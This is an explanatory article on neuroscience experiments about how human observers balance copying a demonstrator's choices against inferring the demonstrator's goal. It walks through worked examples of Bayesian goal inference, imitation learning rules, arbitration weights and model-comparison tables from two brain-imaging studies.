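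Crossing the two features gave four kinds of block. Charpentier and colleagues expected emulation to be strongest in volatile blocks with low token uncertainty, and imitation strongest in stable blocks with high token uncertainty.

Both manipulations have side effects that make the results harder to interpret. High token uncertainty makes emulation harder, but it also reduces the payoff from inferring the goal. When green is valuable, choosing the best machine over the second-best is worth an average of 5.5 cents if token uncertainty is low and 2 cents if it is high. If people copy more when uncertainty is high, they may be responding to the difficulty or to the smaller payoff.

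In simulations by Levy and colleagues, emulation had the largest advantage over action-value imitation when the goal changed on about 10% to 20% of trials. Five switches in 30 trials is within that range. But emulation's advantage over one-step imitation shrank as the goal changed more often. One-step imitation described people better than action-value imitation did, so volatile blocks may have favoured emulation less than the researchers intended.

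### What the task leaves out

The demonstrator never made a mistake, and observers knew it, so a single choice could rule out a colour for certain. Real people are less reliable. If the demonstrator picked the wrong machine 10% of the time, an observer who started with no idea of the goal and saw left chosen over middle would be 82% sure that the goal was blue, instead of certain. The demonstrator also had no reason to deceive observers. An observer who suspected a trick would have to consider what the demonstrator wanted them to believe, which would make inference much harder and copying riskier.

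There were only three possible goals, so one or two informative choices could identify the right one. With ten goals, an observer would need to see at least three or four choices between two options, even if each were as informative as possible. The observer and the demonstrator also wanted the same colour, so unlike in the food experiment, observers never had to allow for different tastes. Because the odds were visible, observers didn't have to learn how the machines worked while inferring the goal.

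The instructions probably made emulation easier too. Participants knew there was a goal to infer and which goals were possible, and they had already practised choosing machines with a known goal. The newcomer in the earlier example, who sees a neighbour take the main road, has no such preparation. The experiment shows how people balance the two strategies when both are available, but people may emulate less when nobody has told them what to look for.

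The task also can't separate copying a choice from copying a movement. Observers saw the demonstrator press a button, and Gonzalez and Chang note that each machine stayed in the same position throughout a block. Someone who copied the position or the button press could look the same as someone who copied the choice of machine. The experiments in *The actions of others act as a pseudo-reward to drive imitation* avoided this problem by reporting the demonstrator's choices abstractly, without showing any movement. The researchers left open whether people would imitate the same way if they could see the action.

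Gonzalez and Chang are concerned more broadly that tightly controlled tasks may lead researchers to models that are too simple to work elsewhere. In ordinary life, people adapt to each other as they interact, whereas the demonstrator in this task never responded to the observer. But the control also lets researchers tell the strategies apart. In a natural conversation or a shared meal, they would rarely know what the demonstrator wanted or which options each person thought they had.

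### Two studies of 30 people

Charpentier and colleagues ran the task twice. Thirty adults took part in Study 1 between November 2017 and January 2018. For Study 2, the researchers recruited 33 more between October 2018 and January 2019. They excluded one for moving too much, one because of an incidental finding and one for missing more than a fifth of the responses, which left 30. The average age was between 31 and 32 in both studies. The procedure was also the same, although the scanner was upgraded between the studies.

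Before collecting data for Study 2, the researchers publicly registered the models they would compare, how they would fit them and how they would analyse the brain scans. They also posted the group brain maps from Study 1 on NeuroVault, a public archive. Study 2 was therefore a real test of the original predictions, because the researchers could not adjust their methods to suit the new data. But they devised the arbitration model they eventually preferred, which uses one-step imitation, after seeing both sets of results, so it still needed a test on new participants. *Emulation and Imitation during Observational Learning* (2025) reports that more than 1,000 people have since done the task online.

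Repeating a small study has a drawback, as Gonzalez and Chang point out. If each study has a 50% chance of detecting a real effect, only a quarter of real effects will show up in both. Combining the two samples would reveal more of them, but there would no longer be an independent check. This trade-off matters mainly for the brain scans, where effects are often weak. The effects on choices were strong enough to appear clearly in each group of 30.

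The figures here for the task and its results come from the 2019 preprint. The final version, *A Neuro-computational Account of Arbitration between Choice Imitation and Goal Emulation*, appeared online in *Neuron* in March 2020. Like the preprint, it reports two brain-imaging studies, the second of which is a preregistered replication.

### Evidence that people use both strategies

The simplest evidence comes from a logistic regression, which estimates how strongly each of several factors predicts a choice between two options while holding the others constant. For every playing trial, Charpentier and colleagues gave the left-hand machine on offer two scores based on the choices the participant had watched since the goal last switched.

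The past-action score measures how much imitation favours the left-hand machine. It goes up by 1 each time the demonstrator chose that machine, goes down by 1 each time they passed it over and stays the same when it was blocked. The inferred-token score measures how much emulation favours the left-hand machine. For each observed choice, the researchers worked out which colours could be valuable and how much more likely the left-hand machine was than the other to give the valuable colour. They then added up these differences.

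In the three-choice example, the left machine has a past-action score of +2. Its inferred-token score is −0.40 if each observation is scored separately and the results are added: +0.075 for each of the two choices that leave green and blue possible, and −0.55 for the one that identifies green. The two scores predict different choices, and the regression relies on such differences to tell the strategies apart.

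Both scores predicted people's choices in both studies. The table gives the average coefficient across participants, with the standard deviation in brackets. A positive coefficient means that people chose the left-hand machine more often when its score was higher.

| Predictor | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Past actions | 0.865 (0.80) | 0.857 (0.60) |
| Inferred tokens | 1.174 (1.00) | 0.843 (0.85) |

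All four averages were well above zero (p < 0.0001), but they do not show which strategy had more influence, because one score counts choices and the other adds up differences in probability.

The demonstrator was always right, so the scores often favour the same machine. People might therefore have used only one strategy, with part of its effect showing up in the regression as an effect of the other. To check, the researchers simulated choices from a model that only emulates and a model that only imitates, and ran the same regression on each set 1,000 times. The emulation model reproduced only the effect of inferred tokens and the imitation model only the effect of past actions, so neither strategy alone could explain the results for the whole group.

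Both coefficients would be positive on average even if half the participants always copied and the other half always emulated, with nobody using both strategies. The large standard deviations show that people did differ considerably. The regression also uses the timing of the goal switches, which observers didn't know. Someone who missed a switch would still be relying on choices made before it, which the scores leave out.

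The regression gives one coefficient for each strategy across the whole session, so when a person uses both, it can't distinguish a constant mix from arbitration. Telling them apart requires a model of what each strategy would choose on every trial.

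## How the two learners work, on the same trials

Charpentier and colleagues built a model learner for each strategy. Each learner receives the demonstrator's choices in the order a participant saw them and, on each playing trial, gives a probability of picking each of the two machines on offer. There is one rule for emulation and two for imitation: action-value imitation and one-step imitation.

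The differences are easiest to see when all three rules are applied to the same short sequence. The machines have the same odds as in the earlier three-choice example, but are labeled by letter instead of position.

| Machine | Green | Red | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75% | 20% | 5% |
| B | 5% | 75% | 20% |
| C | 20% | 5% | 75% |

The observer watches three choices:

1. Machine C is blocked, and the demonstrator picks B over A.
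2. Machine B is blocked, and the demonstrator picks A over C.
3. Machine B is blocked again, and the demonstrator picks A over C again.

It is then the observer's turn, with C blocked, so the choice is between A and B.

### Inferring the goal

The goal-inference learner holds a probability for each colour being the valuable one. All three start at 1/3. Each time the demonstrator chooses, the learner updates them in three steps:

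1. Let a little probability leak from each colour to the others, in case the goal has switched. For green, the rule is: new starting probability = λ × old probability of green + (1 − λ) × the average of the old probabilities of red and blue. Charpentier and colleagues set λ to 0.99.
2. Multiply each colour's probability by 1 if a demonstrator who wanted that colour would have made this choice, and by 0 otherwise.
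3. Divide each result by their total, so that the probabilities again sum to 1.

The multipliers in step 2 are all-or-nothing because the demonstrator never makes a mistake. Choosing B over A fits red and blue but not green, because A is a much better machine for green. Choosing A over C fits green and red but not blue.

| After the demonstrator picks | Green | Red | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
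| B over A | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| A over C | 0.010 | 0.990 | 0 |
| A over C | 0.015 | 0.985 | 0 |

Red is the only colour that fits all three choices. Green still has a probability of about 1.5% because the goal could have switched to green after the first choice, and the two later choices would look the same.

To choose a machine, the learner weights the machine's odds by these probabilities. For A, this gives:

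value of A = 0.75 × P(green) + 0.2 × P(red) + 0.05 × P(blue)

The result is the chance that the machine will give a valuable token, which is about 0.21 for A and 0.74 for B, so the learner favours B. The softmax rule turns the difference into a probability. With an inverse temperature of 5, the learner picks B about 93% of the time.

High token uncertainty weakens this preference. If each machine gave its three colours 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, A would be worth 0.30 and B 0.50, and the learner would pick B only about 72% of the time. The copying rules don't use these odds, so their predictions would stay the same.

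### Why the learner needs a leak

Without the leak, a colour that reached a probability of 0 would stay there, because multiplying 0 by anything gives 0. Suppose the goal switches from red to blue after the third choice and the demonstrator then picks C over A. Only blue fits that choice. A learner without a leak would already have ruled out blue, so every colour would end up at 0. A learner with the leak starts the trial 98.5% confident in red but still gives blue a probability of 0.005, which step 3 raises to 1 after this single choice.

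However, the learner misses some switches. If the demonstrator chooses between A and B after the goal has changed to blue, they pick B, as they would have for red. The learner becomes slightly more confident in red, which is no longer the goal. It can detect the switch only when the demonstrator chooses between two machines that the old and new goals rank differently.

A λ of 0.99 implies that the goal rarely switches, but in volatile blocks it switched on about one trial in six. Charpentier and colleagues chose this value because it helped the learner perform well in simulations. As long as the goal switched on no more than a fifth of trials, the best λ was as close to 1 as possible while still leaving a small leak. This makes sense when the demonstrator never errs, because one contradictory choice corrects the learner anyway and a larger leak would only discard useful evidence. The researchers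 also fitted a version in which λ could differ between participants, in case some people expected more switches than there were.

### Why it multiplies instead of adding

Charpentier and colleagues also tested a form of emulation that doesn't use Bayesian updating. Each colour has a value that starts at 0 and moves towards 1 when the demonstrator's choice fits that colour, or towards −1 when it doesn't. A learning rate sets what fraction of the remaining distance the value moves. This is the prediction-error rule from earlier, applied to goals.

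With a learning rate of 0.3, the three choices bring red to 0.66, green to 0.36 and blue to −0.36. Machine B is only slightly ahead of A, at 0.44 to 0.39. If the demonstrator picked A over C again on a fourth trial, this learner would switch to A, even though that choice adds no new information. Each choice of A over C counts in favour of green as well as red, and enough of them can outweigh the first choice, which ruled green out. Multiplying avoids this because a colour that has failed once stays close to 0 until a later choice contradicts the favourite.

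The participants' choices gave some support to multiplying. The multiplying version had a lower Bayesian Information Criterion in both studies, at 2,416 against 2,610 in Study 1 and 2,458 against 2,537 in Study 2. But the two versions predicted held-out choices about equally well, each doing slightly better in one study.

### The same idea in a maze

The goal-inference learner is a simple case of inverse planning, which Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) proposed as a general account of how people understand actions in *Action understanding as inverse planning*. The observer has a model of how a rational person would act to reach each possible goal, and uses Bayesian updating to infer from the person's actions how likely each goal is.

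In their model, the person being watched usually takes the best action but sometimes takes a worse one, and an inverse temperature sets how often. The 1s and 0s in the token task correspond to an inverse temperature so high that mistakes never happen. If it were 5 instead, someone who wanted red would pick B over A 94% of the time, and someone who wanted blue would do so only 68% of the time, because B's advantage for blue is small. After seeing that choice, the observer would give red a probability of 57%, blue 41% and green 2%, whereas with a perfect demonstrator red and blue are equally likely. Token uncertainty would also matter more, because it would make the goal harder to infer as well as harder to act on.

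Baker and colleagues tested the account with short animations of "aliens" moving through simple mazes towards one of three marked places. Each animation paused partway, and 16 people rated how likely each place was to be the alien's goal. The researchers compared the ratings with several models. In one, the goal never changed. In another, it could change after any step with a fixed probability, γ, which has much the same effect as the leak. A third used only the latest step and treated whatever the alien had just moved towards as its goal.

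The model with changing goals matched people's ratings best, with a correlation of 0.97, compared with 0.96 for the model that used only the latest step and 0.82 for the model with a fixed goal. The overall correlations barely separated the top two models because, on most paths, the latest step and the whole path pointed to the same place. The researchers therefore looked at paths where the latest step was ambiguous but an earlier one was informative. For example, some aliens walked around a wall with a gap in it, which made little sense if they were heading for the place straight through the gap. People rated the other place nearly twice as likely, while the latest-step model rated the two places about equally, so people were also using the alien's earlier steps.

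In a second experiment, people saw the alien's whole path and judged what it had wanted at an earlier point. The fixed-goal model fit these judgments much worse than the model with changing goals, with correlations of 0.57 and 0.95. The best value of γ was 0.25 in the first experiment and 0.65 in the second, so how readily people infer a change of goal seems to depend on what they are asked. These experiments show that people can infer goals roughly as the token-task learner does. But participants only reported what they thought the goal was, so the results do not show whether people rely on such inferences when they could copy instead.

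Baker and colleagues treat the latest-step rule as the extreme case of a model in which the goal can change freely after every step. Something similar happens in the token task if λ falls to 0.5. The goal-inference learner then gives so little weight to the first choice that it puts green at 47% and red at 53%. This makes machine A worth 0.46 and B 0.42, so the learner picks A, as an imitator would. An observer who infers goals but expects them to change all the time can therefore be hard to tell from one who copies.

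The calculation is much easier than in Collette and colleagues' food experiment, where observers knew the demonstrator's tastes and had to infer the machines' odds. Here the learner has to infer which of only three possible goals the demonstrator has. The odds determine exactly which choices fit each goal, so the learner can apply the Bayesian rule without approximation.

### Copying by keeping a running score

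Action-value imitation gives each machine a value that starts at 0. After each of the demonstrator's choices, the values change by a fraction set by the learning rate, *a*:

value of the chosen machine = old value + a × (1 − old value)

value of the machine passed over = old value + a × (−1 − old value)

Values therefore stay between −1 and 1. In the food experiment, by contrast, the basic imitation model could only raise them. The action prediction error is the gap between 1 and the chosen machine's old value, and it is large when the demonstrator makes a choice the learner did not expect.

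The example assumes that a machine loses value only if it was available and the demonstrator didn't choose it, so a blocked machine keeps its value. Charpentier and colleagues' equations lower the value of "unchosen" actions, which could also be read to include blocked ones. Excluding blocked machines is the more sensible reading, since the demonstrator had no chance to choose them, and it matches the researchers' regression, which scores a blocked machine as 0.

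| After the demonstrator picks | Value of A | Value of B | A and B if *a* is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B over A | −a | a | −0.50 and 0.50 |
| A over C | a² | a | 0.25 and 0.50 |
| A over C | a + a² − a³ | a | 0.63 and 0.50 |

After two choices, the demonstrator has chosen each machine once but has also passed over A. The learner still favours B, because *a*² is smaller than *a* for any learning rate *a* between 0 and 1. The third choice puts A ahead by *a*² × (1 − *a*), which is always positive but never more than about 0.15. With a learning rate of 0.5 and an inverse temperature of 5, the learner picks A about 65% of the time, a much weaker preference than the goal-inference learner's 93% for B with the same inverse temperature.

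The result after two choices depends on the assumption about blocked machines. If B had lost value while blocked, it would have fallen to −*a*², and A would already have been ahead.

### Copying the latest choice

One-step imitation needs no learning rate. It compares the two machines on offer and gives a score of 1 to the one the demonstrator chose more recently and −1 to the other. If the demonstrator has chosen neither, the learner guesses. The probability of copying is:

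P(copy) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β))

With a β of 2, the learner copies the demonstrator's last choice about 88% of the time, regardless of how many times the demonstrator has made that choice. In the example, the last choice was A, so the learner usually picks A.

Despite its name, the rule sometimes requires the observer to remember more than the last choice. If A were blocked on the observer's turn, the observer would have to go back to the demonstrator's first choice and pick B over C. All three rules would give B in that case, and A if the choice were between A and C. They differ only when the choice is between A and B.

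| Rule | Choice between A and B after two observations | After three |
|---|---|---|
| Goal inference | B | B |
| Action-value imitation | B | A |
| One-step imitation | A | A |

The middle column shows that the two copying rules can disagree. An observer who picks B at that point might be emulating or keeping a running score of the demonstrator's choices. After three observations, the copying rules agree, and choosing B suggests emulation.

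An observer could also arrive at B by remembering the first choice, the only time the demonstrator faced A and B together, and picking B as the demonstrator did. Neither copying rule works this way, because neither tracks which two machines were offered together, and none of the ten models that Charpentier and colleagues compared includes a rule for copying by pair. While the goal stays the same, an observer who copies this way always chooses correctly from pairs they have seen, so their choices could easily be mistaken for emulation.

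The earlier three-choice example does not have this weakness, because the observer had to choose between two machines that the demonstrator had never faced together. Token uncertainty could also help, since someone who copies the demonstrator's choice for each pair of machines has no reason to respond to the odds.

### Learning from choices and rewards together

In the token task, observers never saw what their own choices were worth, but in most research on imitation they do. Burke, Tobler and colleagues (2010) used one such task in the experiment mentioned earlier, which separated prediction errors about choices from prediction errors about rewards. They reported it in *Neural mechanisms of observational learning* (Kang and colleagues later gave their review the same title). Twenty-one people repeatedly chose between two abstract images, one of which gave a good result 80% of the time and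 the other 20%. Before each choice, they saw another player's choice, both the choice and its result, or neither. The other player was in fact a computer program.

People did better the more they could see. They made the same choice as the other player on 66.4% of trials when they saw only choices, but on 41.1% when they also saw the results. They therefore copied mainly when they couldn't see the results. The images swapped sides at random, so people were copying the choice of image rather than the direction of a button press.

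In the researchers' model of the choices-only condition, the observer starts with a probability of picking each image and expects the other player to choose in the same way. The action prediction error is 1 minus the probability of the choice the player then makes. The observer adds a fraction of this error, the imitation factor κ, to the probability of picking the same image:

new probability = old probability + κ × (1 − old probability)

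Burke and colleagues give the example of an observer who has learned nothing yet and so starts at 0.5. The first choice the observer sees produces an error of 0.5. If κ were 0.4, the probability of copying that choice would rise to 0.7. If the player made the same choice again, the error would be 0.3, and the probability would rise to 0.82. Observers then make their own choice, see the result and adjust the images' values in the usual way.

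Burke and colleagues noted that researchers usually used sophisticated Bayesian models to explain how people learn from actions alone, and proposed this simpler rule as an alternative. They also found a signal in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex that rose with the size of the action prediction error. Morishita and Suzuki still describe this error as driving imitation. But the experiment had only two images and no visible goal, so people had little to infer beyond which image was better. It shows that a simple copying rule can work, but doesn't show whether people would prefer it to emulation if they had the choice.

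### Does copying change what the observer values?

A person who copies a choice may come to like the option more, or may just follow along for the moment. Najar, Bonnet and colleagues compared these possibilities in *The actions of others act as a pseudo-reward to drive imitation*. They tested three accounts:

- Under decision biasing, seeing a choice makes the observer more likely to copy it next time but leaves their values unchanged.
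- Under model-based imitation, the observer works out how much the demonstrator values each option and leans towards the ones the demonstrator prefers.
- Under value shaping, the demonstrator's choice changes the observer's own value for the option, as if the observer had received a reward.

The equation for value shaping is:

new value of the demonstrator's choice = old value + imitation rate × (1 − old value)

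This is the basic learning rule with the outcome set to 1, so seeing someone choose an option has the same effect as receiving a reward of 1 at the same learning rate.

In the first two experiments, with 24 and 44 people, participants learned by trial and error which of two symbols was more likely to win a point. Between their own turns, they saw another player's choices but not the results. A computer generated these choices, although participants believed they were watching each other. It picked the better symbol 80% of the time when simulating a skilled player and 20% of the time when simulating an unskilled one.

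With the skilled player, value shaping fit best in both experiments. The researchers estimated that it described about 90% of participants in the first and nearly all in the second. With the unskilled player, a model in which people ignored the other player fit best. Value shaping also fit best in data from 302 people in an earlier study, in which the odds drifted over time and the demonstrators' choices came from real players. It described an estimated 53% of participants in that study.

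Najar and colleagues also looked for patterns that would distinguish the accounts. Participants sometimes saw several demonstrations or took several turns of their own in a row. If copying were only a passing bias, a demonstration should affect the observer's next choice more than the one after it. The effect lasted longer than a passing bias would, and decision biasing could not reproduce it, even in a version that let demonstrations build up in short-term memory. Value shaping and model-based imitation both predicted a lasting effect, although value shaping came numerically closer to the data.

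The procedure could have made the effect stronger, because after each demonstration participants had to select the same symbol themselves before they could go on. Choosing an option may itself make a person like it more, so some of the change in value might come from the participant's own response and not from watching. The experiments had no condition in which people only watched.

Participants gave more weight to their own results than to the other player's choices, even when that player was more skilled. They also adjusted how much they copied. In the first two experiments, a version of value shaping in which observers copy more when the demonstrator agrees with their current preference fit better than the basic version. This lets observers judge a demonstrator's skill without seeing any results, though it could also lead them to trust people who share their mistakes. Observers in the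 token task didn't need to do this, because they knew that the demonstrator was always right.

### Why different tasks could favour different rules

Value shaping and action-value imitation change the value of the chosen option in the same way, but that value represents different things. In value shaping, the demonstrator's choices and the observer's own rewards both contribute to a single value for each option, whereas action-value imitation keeps a separate record of what the demonstrator has chosen. The two are indistinguishable in the token task because observers never found out whether their own tokens were worth anything, so they had no reward-based values for the demonstrator's choices to change.

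One-step imitation is less like value shaping, because it uses only the demonstrator's latest choice. It also differs from decision biasing, because the observer keeps using that choice until the demonstrator makes a new one, so it can guide several of the observer's turns in a row. The lasting effect in Najar and colleagues' experiments would therefore not rule out one-step imitation. Better evidence against it is their finding that earlier demonstrations still influenced people after a more recent one.

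It can still make sense to add up past choices in one task and copy only the latest in another. Najar and colleagues' skilled player chose the better symbol 80% of the time, and that symbol stayed the same throughout a block, so the majority of three choices was more reliable than the latest one, at about 90%. In the token task, the demonstrator was never wrong, but older choices could be out of date. If the goal switched at random on one trial in six, it would have a 42% chance of changing at least once in three trials, and a running score would then mix choices made for different goals. Value shaping also fit the data in which the odds drifted, so this cannot be the whole explanation, although those demonstrators made mistakes too.

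The tasks also differ in how much an observer gains by inferring a goal. When the same two symbols are always available and the demonstrator wants the same thing as the observer, copying leads to the same choice as working out why the demonstrator prefers one symbol, and takes less effort. Model-based imitation fit worse than value shaping under these conditions, but the task showed no odds and never required choosing an option that the demonstrator had not chosen. The poorer fit is therefore weak evidence about whether people emulate in the token task.

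Najar and colleagues offer a related explanation. When people can learn from their own rewards, other people's choices are a secondary source of information, and adding them to existing values is simpler than building a separate model of the demonstrator. When those choices are the only source, people have more reason to work out what the demonstrator wants. One way to test this would be to show observers what their own tokens were worth, though that would also let them find the valuable colour by trial and error.

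## How control shifts between copying and goal inference

When an observer both copies and infers goals, the two strategies sometimes favor different choices on a playing trial. Charpentier and colleagues based their rule for resolving this conflict on research into how people learn from their own rewards, where habit and planning can conflict in a similar way.

*Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and striatal systems for behavioural control* proposed that the habit-like (model-free) and planning (model-based) systems compete for control, and that the less uncertain one wins because it seems more accurate. Lee, Shimojo and O'Doherty (2014), in *Neural Computations Underlying Arbitration between Model-Based and Model-free Learning*, reported evidence that the brain divides control between them in much this way, according to how reliable each system's predictions are.

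Models of this kind estimate each learner's reliability from its recent prediction errors. In the version that *Model-based and model-free pain avoidance learning* describes, the habit-like learner compares the outcome it expected with the one it got, and the planning learner compares the situation it expected with the one that followed. The fewer surprises a learner has had lately, the more control it gets. Suppose a driver knows the local roads and also has a usual route to work. If roadworks make familiar turnings lead to unfamiliar places, the driver's mental map predicts badly and habit gains control. If the roads are the same but the usual route has become slow, habit predicts badly and planning gains control.

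Charpentier and colleagues expected imitation and emulation to share control on the same principle.

### Scoring each strategy

The first version of their rule gives each strategy a reliability score. For emulation, the score depends on the entropy of the machines' values, where a machine's value is its chance of giving the valuable token:

entropy = −Σ value × log₂(value)

emulation reliability = 1 − (entropy − lowest entropy) / (highest entropy − lowest entropy)

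Entropy is low when one machine stands out and high when all three look alike. The second formula reverses the scale and makes it run from 0 to 1. The researchers took the lowest and highest entropies from practice trials.

The score for imitation depends on the action prediction error, the gap between 1 and the copied value of the machine the demonstrator has just chosen:

imitation reliability = 1 − (error − smallest error) / (largest error − smallest error)

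The difference between the two scores sets the arbitration weight, ω, which is emulation's share of control:

ω = 1 / (1 + e^−(emulation reliability − imitation reliability + δ))

The emulation bias, δ, is a person's standing lean towards emulation (if positive) or imitation (if negative). The last step mixes the two strategies' predictions:

P(choose A) = ω × P(emulation chooses A) + (1 − ω) × P(imitation chooses A)

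In the three-choice example from the previous section, the goal-inference learner's values for machines A, B and C after the third choice are 0.21, 0.74 and 0.05, which gives an entropy of 1.02 bits. For illustration, the lower limit can be 0.99 bits, the entropy when the observer is certain of the goal and the odds are clear, and the upper limit 1.585 bits, the entropy when all three machines look equally good. Emulation reliability is then 0.96.

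In action-value imitation with a learning rate of 0.5, machine A has a copied value of 0.25 just before the demonstrator's third choice, so the error is 0.75. Errors can range from 0 to 2, so imitation reliability is about 0.63. With a δ of 0, the weight on emulation, ω, is 0.58. The probability of choosing B is 93% under emulation and 35% under imitation, so the observer picks B about 69% of the time.

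### Dropping imitation's score

Charpentier and colleagues revised the rule after the brain signals for imitation failed to replicate in Study 2. In the revised version, the observer copies the demonstrator's latest available choice, and emulation reliability alone sets the weight:

ω = 1 / (1 + e^−(emulation reliability + δ))

When emulation is unreliable, control shifts towards copying, regardless of how well copying has been working. The abstract of *A Neuro-computational Account of Arbitration between Choice Imitation and Goal Emulation* describes control as weighted "toward the most reliable strategy". That fits the original rule better than the revised one, which doesn't involve comparing the two strategies' reliability.

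The table applies the revised rule to five situations, with the same illustrative limits as before. Odds are "clear" in blocks with low token uncertainty (75%, 20% and 5%) and "unclear" in blocks with high token uncertainty (50%, 30% and 20%).

| Observer's situation | Entropy (bits) | Emulation reliability | ω if δ is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear odds, certain of the goal | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
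| Clear odds, two goals equally likely | 1.41 | 0.29 | 0.57 |
| Unclear odds, certain of the goal | 1.49 | 0.17 | 0.54 |
| Unclear odds, two goals equally likely | 1.56 | 0.04 | 0.51 |
| No idea of the goal | 1.58 | 0.00 | 0.50 |

The weight ω covers a narrow range, because reliability runs from 0 to 1 and the formula has no parameter to magnify its effect, as an inverse temperature does for differences in value. When δ is 0, ω can only move between 0.50 and 0.73. The range is widest when δ is −0.5, at about 25 percentage points (0.38 to 0.62). Someone with a δ of 2 stays between 0.88 and 0.95, and someone with a δ of −2 stays between 0.12 and 0.27. The original rule allows about twice as much movement, because the difference between the two scores can run from −1 to 1.

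The revised rule therefore describes people who adjust a mixture slightly from trial to trial. It cannot describe someone who emulates whenever the goal is clear and copies whenever it is not, because that person's ω would have to jump between 1 and 0. If such people exist, the model will fit them with an intermediate weight. In *Individual differences in autism-like traits are associated with reduced goal emulation*, Wu, Oh and colleagues (2024) list an "uncertainty weight" among the arbitration parameters they estimated for each person. This parameter could let control shift further in some people than in others.

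The revision also changes what a δ of 0 means. In the original rule, it means no bias toward either strategy, because ω is 0.5 when the two are equally reliable. In the revised rule, ω never falls below 0.5 when δ is 0. The neutral value of δ is closer to −0.5, so δ values from the two versions can't be compared directly.

### What the reliability score measures

The reliability score combines uncertainty about the demonstrator's goal with difficulty in acting on it, and in this task the difficulty can matter more. Oddly, an observer torn between two goals scores 0.29 when the odds are clear (second row of the table), while one who is certain of the goal scores only 0.17 when the odds are unclear (third row).

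An ideal observer would not shift control this way. Someone who is certain that green is valuable should pick the machine with the best chance of green, whether its odds are 75% or 50%. Copying can never beat that choice and will sometimes be worse. Low reliability at unclear odds therefore means that the machines differ less, which makes the right one harder to spot and reduces the benefit of finding it. It doesn't mean that emulation is likely to pick the wrong machine.

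Charpentier and colleagues acknowledge that emulation is least reliable when it is most difficult. People who copy more when the odds are unclear could therefore be responding to low reliability, to difficulty or to the smaller payoff. Research on how people learn from their own rewards has tried to separate such influences. For example, *Task complexity interacts with state-space uncertainty* treats task complexity and uncertainty about what actions lead to as separate factors in the balance between habit and planning.

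The emulation score also measures confidence, whereas the models of habit and planning use a record of recent errors. When the goal-inference learner misses a switch, as in the earlier example of red and blue, its reliability therefore stays close to 1 even though its inference is wrong. Gonzalez and Chang explain the original rule by saying that a strategy gains weight when it predicts the demonstrator's choices accurately. This is true of the imitation score, but the emulation score depends only on how far apart the machines' values are.

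The rule also cannot save the observer any effort. To find out how reliable emulation is, the observer must first infer the goal and use it to value every machine, and by then emulation has already produced its answer. If people copy to avoid thinking, they must decide when to copy using a cue that takes less effort to assess, such as how similar the machines look.

### Comparing ten models

Charpentier and colleagues compared ten models in two ways. First, they measured held-out accuracy by averaging the parameters of 24 participants and using those averages to predict the choices of the other six. They did this for each group of six, and ran the whole procedure on 100 different groupings. Second, they calculated an integrated version of the Bayesian Information Criterion (iBIC), which averages a model's fit over an assumed bell curve of parameters across the group. Higher accuracy and lower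 iBIC are better.

| Model | Accuracy, Study 1 | Accuracy, Study 2 | iBIC, Study 1 | iBIC, Study 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emulation, λ fixed at 0.99 | 67.8% | 66.1% | 2,416 | 2,458 |
| 2. Emulation, λ differs between people | 68.3% | 67.9% | 2,384 | 2,368 |
| 3. Action-value imitation, constant learning rate | 71.3% | 71.6% | 2,448 | 2,455 |
| 4. Action-value imitation, changing learning rate | 70.5% | 69.8% | 2,493 | 2,472 |
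| 5. Emulation by adding, constant learning rate | 67.1% | 67.4% | 2,610 | 2,537 |
| 6. Emulation by adding, changing learning rate | 65.4% | 64.8% | 2,724 | 2,597 |
| 7. Arbitration, original rule | 76.5% | 74.9% | 2,296 | 2,321 |
| 8. Arbitration, original rule, λ differs between people | 73.9% | 72.1% | 2,367 | 2,291 |
| 9. Learning from the tokens shown | 58.7% | 58.5% | 3,046 | 3,052 |
| 10. Arbitration, revised rule | 76.5% | 76.2% | 2,236 | 2,241 |

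All three arbitration models beat every single-strategy model on both measures in both studies. The best, Model 10, predicted roughly four more of each person's 80 choices than the best single-strategy model, a gain of about five percentage points. This is good evidence that combining copying and goal inference describes the group better than either strategy alone.

Of the single-strategy models, imitation has the higher accuracy, but emulation has the lower, and so better, iBIC once λ can differ between people. This may be because the accuracy test applies the same average parameters to everyone, which penalises a strategy that people use in very different ways. Levy and colleagues also compared single-strategy models by iBIC in their fishing game, and emulation again did better.

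The revised rule's advantage over the original is less clear than the advantage of mixing. Charpentier and colleagues describe Model 10 as more accurate than Model 7 in both studies, but the two tie at 76.5% in Study 1, and Model 10 leads by 1.3 percentage points in Study 2. Model 10's iBIC is better by 60 in Study 1 and 80 in Study 2, partly because it has three parameters and Model 7 has four.

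Model 10 also makes two changes at once, replacing action-value imitation with one-step imitation and removing imitation reliability from the weight. Any improvement could come from the first change alone. Testing this would require a model that pairs one-step imitation with the original rule, or at least one that uses only one-step imitation, and the ten models include neither. The comparison therefore supports the two changes together more strongly than it supports the claim that emulation reliability alone sets the balance.

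### Changing goals and unclear odds

Charpentier and colleagues used Model 7 to calculate ω for every trial and averaged it within each kind of block. In Study 1, the average was 0.604 in blocks with frequent switches and clear odds, where they had predicted the most emulation, and 0.474 in blocks with a stable goal and unclear odds, where they had predicted the most imitation. In Study 2, the corresponding averages were 0.550 and 0.434. Volatility and token uncertainty each had a clear, separate effect on ω in both studies.

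The formula largely guarantees these differences, so they are not direct evidence that people shifted strategy. Unclear odds raise the entropy of the machines' values, which lowers ω, and frequent switches of goal produce larger action prediction errors, which raise it. Both effects occur for anyone the model is fitted to, whatever that person chose. People's average weights varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.25 to 0.29, but the reported t-statistics imply that the shift between the two kinds of block had a standard deviation of only about 0.05. People whose weights were far apart therefore shifted by almost the same amount, as they would if the shift came mainly from the formula.

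The revised rule would not predict the effect of volatility. Because it omits imitation reliability, erratic choices by the demonstrator can no longer push control towards emulation. Frequent switches might reduce emulation slightly, because some leave the observer unsure which of two new goals is right. The weights that Charpentier and colleagues report for each condition all come from the original rule.

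Their other analysis depends less on the formula because it uses no arbitration model. For each person, they averaged the probability that the emulation-only Model 2 gave to the person's actual choices, then subtracted the same average for the imitation-only Model 3. A positive difference means that emulation described the choices better.

| Kind of block | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Goal changes often, clear odds | 0.059 | 0.061 |
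| Stable goal, clear odds | 0.051 | 0.050 |
| Goal changes often, unclear odds | 0.007 | 0.009 |
| Stable goal, unclear odds | −0.053 | −0.045 |

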